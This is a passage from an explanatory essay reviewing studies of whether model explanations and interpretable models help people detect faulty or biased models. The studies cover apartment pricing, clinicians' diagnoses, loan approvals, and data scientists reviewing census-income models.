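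People who saw the two-variable formula were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-variable model with its formula hidden, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't.

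The paper reports this difference as a test statistic, $t$. For two groups of about equal size, $2t/\sqrt{\text{degrees of freedom}}$ gives the difference in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The table shows how much less people corrected the price when the formula was visible.

| Experiment | People compared | Shortfall in correction |
|---|---|---|
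| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices cut to typical US levels | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3. People estimate every price before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning about the unusual apartment | 403 | 0.00 (not significant) |

These effects are small. In the first experiment, the shortfall works out at roughly 37,000 dollars on the apartment priced at 1.5 million. The two-variable formula also valued an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms at 1.19 million dollars, though it had sold for 649,000. In the first two experiments, people with no model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than people with a model of any kind.

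Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants had already estimated all the prices, so they may have noticed the odd apartments before they saw the model. In the fourth, people saw a warning in red text that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning removed the shortfall for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, it cut the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.17, which was no longer statistically significant.

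These results fit the distraction theory but don't prove it, because a warning could also help people who had noticed the bathrooms but trusted the formula anyway. A warning also helped in the blinded study of planted image signals, where explanations were not much use to people who didn't know that something might be wrong.

The researchers suggest that software could flag unusual cases automatically. That would help with three-bathroom apartments, but probably not with the asthma pattern, because a pneumonia patient with asthma isn't unusual.

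### Clinicians shown a biased model

Medical training doesn't protect people from a faulty model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study led by Sarah Jabbour and published in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed the cause of patients' respiratory failure from their histories, test results and chest X-rays. They saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others, such as a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that influenced the model.

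Without a model, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps' apparent benefit of about 2 points with the biased model could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point benefit would not offset the 11.3-point loss.

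According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, clinicians also chose the correct treatment less often with the biased model (55.1% of the time) than without a model (70.3%).

Some of the heat maps looked plainly wrong. When the biased model was using age, they highlighted bones, whose density is a clue to age, rather than the lungs. But clinicians had to work out from this that the model was estimating age. A curve that jumped at age 80 would have shown the fault much more directly. The study is therefore better evidence against heat maps than against interpretable models.

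Other studies of medical explanations have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. But *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, found that when both the reader and the model were wrong, seeing the explanation for the model's answer moved readers towards the right one, apparently because it made them reconsider their own judgement.

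### Bias that arrives through a college

Unfairness may be harder to notice when a model uses a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers took applications from a real lending website, added an invented gender or college to each, and trained models to be biased against women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw the college instead and used a model biased against women's colleges.

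The models were logistic regressions, and the explanation was a bar chart showing how much some of the variables contributed to the prediction, taken directly from the model's weights. The study therefore tests interpretable models more closely than the clinicians' heat maps did. Each participant judged ten applicants. The researchers then disclosed that the model had approved women at about two-thirds the rate of men, and they told some of the participants who saw applicants' colleges which ones were women's colleges. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

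The table shows how explanations and disclosures changed people's ratings of the model's fairness and the share of women they approved. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Change | Fairness rating | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Gender visible: add explanations | −0.89 | −13 points |
| College visible: add explanations | +0.11* | −7 points |
| Gender visible, with explanations: disclose the bias | −0.01* | +8 points |
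| College visible, with explanations: disclose the bias and the women's colleges | −0.66 | +10 points |

People recognised that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender counting against an applicant, but not when it showed a college counting against her. In both cases, they approved fewer women than did people who saw only the predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's decisions.

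Participants' comments support this. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings. The participant had read the chart correctly but invented a reason for what it showed. Chang and colleagues give zip code as an example of a variable that can carry racial bias in an additive model, and a reader might explain away its curve in the same way.

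The disclosures undid some of this harm, but people who had both explanations and disclosures didn't make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. The disclosures also contained exactly what a reviewer would be trying to discover, so they are more like the result of an audit than an aid to reading the model.

The people in this study weren't loan officers, and each judged only five women per round. Their decisions were fairer than the model's in every condition, so explanations weakened people's correction of its bias but didn't eliminate it. The researchers estimated that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. The invented data linked being a woman with late repayment, so agreeing with the biased model improved accuracy on those data, much as the asthma pattern improved the pneumonia model's test score.

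### Data scientists reviewing a whole model

The apartment experiments include an informal example of people finding a fault by reading a whole model. The researchers chose the unusual apartments after seeing from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with an opaque model. However, they were looking for a weakness, and the formula had only two variables.

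Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, came closer to testing how people review a model before its release. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset from the 1994 US census, a model trained to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and a tool for examining the model. Six had a generalized additive model and could see its curves. The other five had an opaque model with SHAP, a post hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the input variables.

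The researchers built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each.

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38, for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| The same employer listed under three names, such as "Federal Worker" and "Federal Employee" | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
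| Data from 1994 used to make predictions today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants found about two and a half of the six problems on average. The last two problems required general caution more than close reading. On the first four, which concern particular variables, participants succeeded in only 11 of 44 attempts. The scoring was generous, since any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. The questions also pointed participants to the right variable, which is help a real reviewer wouldn't have.

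The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions. One participant with the additive model wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The curve showed the fault, but the participant took this as a reason to believe it. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

A follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same models. For some participants, the researchers rearranged the variable names in the plots so that the least important variables seemed to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the difference was larger with the additive model than with SHAP. Participants also read the additive model's plots more accurately and with less effort. These results give some support to interpretable models,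 but few participants in any group said they were suspicious, and about two-thirds of all participants leaned towards calling the model ready for use. Caruana, one of the researchers, helped develop this kind of additive model.

One problem was that people didn't know what the plots meant. When asked what the score on a curve's vertical axis represented, only 1.9% of survey respondents described it accurately, and another 7.5% were partly accurate. In the pneumonia model, that score is a contribution to the log-odds of death. Someone who doesn't know this could still notice that asthma lowers the predicted risk when it should raise it, but couldn't tell whether the effect was large enough to matter.

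### Plots that save too much time

Some of those mistakes might have happened without any tool, and the 2020 study had no group without one. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included such a group in an experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners, using the same census data, including the false ages. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which variable they would remove and why the model had misclassified someone. Those without a tool had to investigate the model mostly with their own code, though they could ask for hints.

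| Tool | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 minutes | 59.2% |
| Additive model, plots | 3.9 minutes | 44.2% |
| SHAP, plots | 4.6 minutes | 42.4% |
| Additive model, interactive tool | 3.3 minutes | 40.9% |
| SHAP, interactive tool | 4.6 minutes | 41.7% |

Random guessing would score 40% on average, because each question had five options and two counted as correct. The people who could read the additive model's curves scored only slightly higher.

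Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People can take an answer straight from a finished plot, but they must decide what to look for when they produce their own. The interactive tools didn't solve this problem. Participants found them harder to use than the plots and spent no more time on the questions.

The design may exaggerate the effect, though. For each question, the researchers wrote one wrong option to match whatever stood out in the plot. For example, when they asked why the model had made a certain prediction, that option was based on a large negative bar for the model's constant term. People without the plots had less reason to choose it. Each group also had only 22 to 25 people, and the questions mostly tested whether people understood the model, not whether they would refuse to release it.

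### Who reads the model, and how

The participants in both of these studies knew about machine learning, while the argument for interpretable models relies on someone who knows the subject. This difference may be important because a doctor who expects asthma to raise the risk of death has a reason to question a curve that shows it lowering the risk. A data scientist has no such expectation about 38-year-olds, although a sudden jump in income at exactly that age should look odd to anyone. The pneumonia team also had the doctors and the model builders in the same meeting, whereas these participants worked alone.

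In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to call the model ready. These correlations don't show that training would make someone a better reviewer, but they do suggest that results from inexperienced readers may underestimate how well experts would do.

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) studied 57 people and found that the number of kinks in a curve, the points where it changes between rising and falling, predicted how much mental effort it took to read. In additive models, smooth splines should therefore be easier to read than the jagged curves that come from decision trees, but in Chang's experiments the standard tree method recovered the true patterns better.

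Reviewers could also make their own estimates before they see the model, as people did in the third apartment experiment. Doctors could write down whether they expect each condition to raise or lower a patient's risk, and by roughly how much, before they see the curves. Their expectation about asthma would then be on paper before they could explain away a disagreement with the model.
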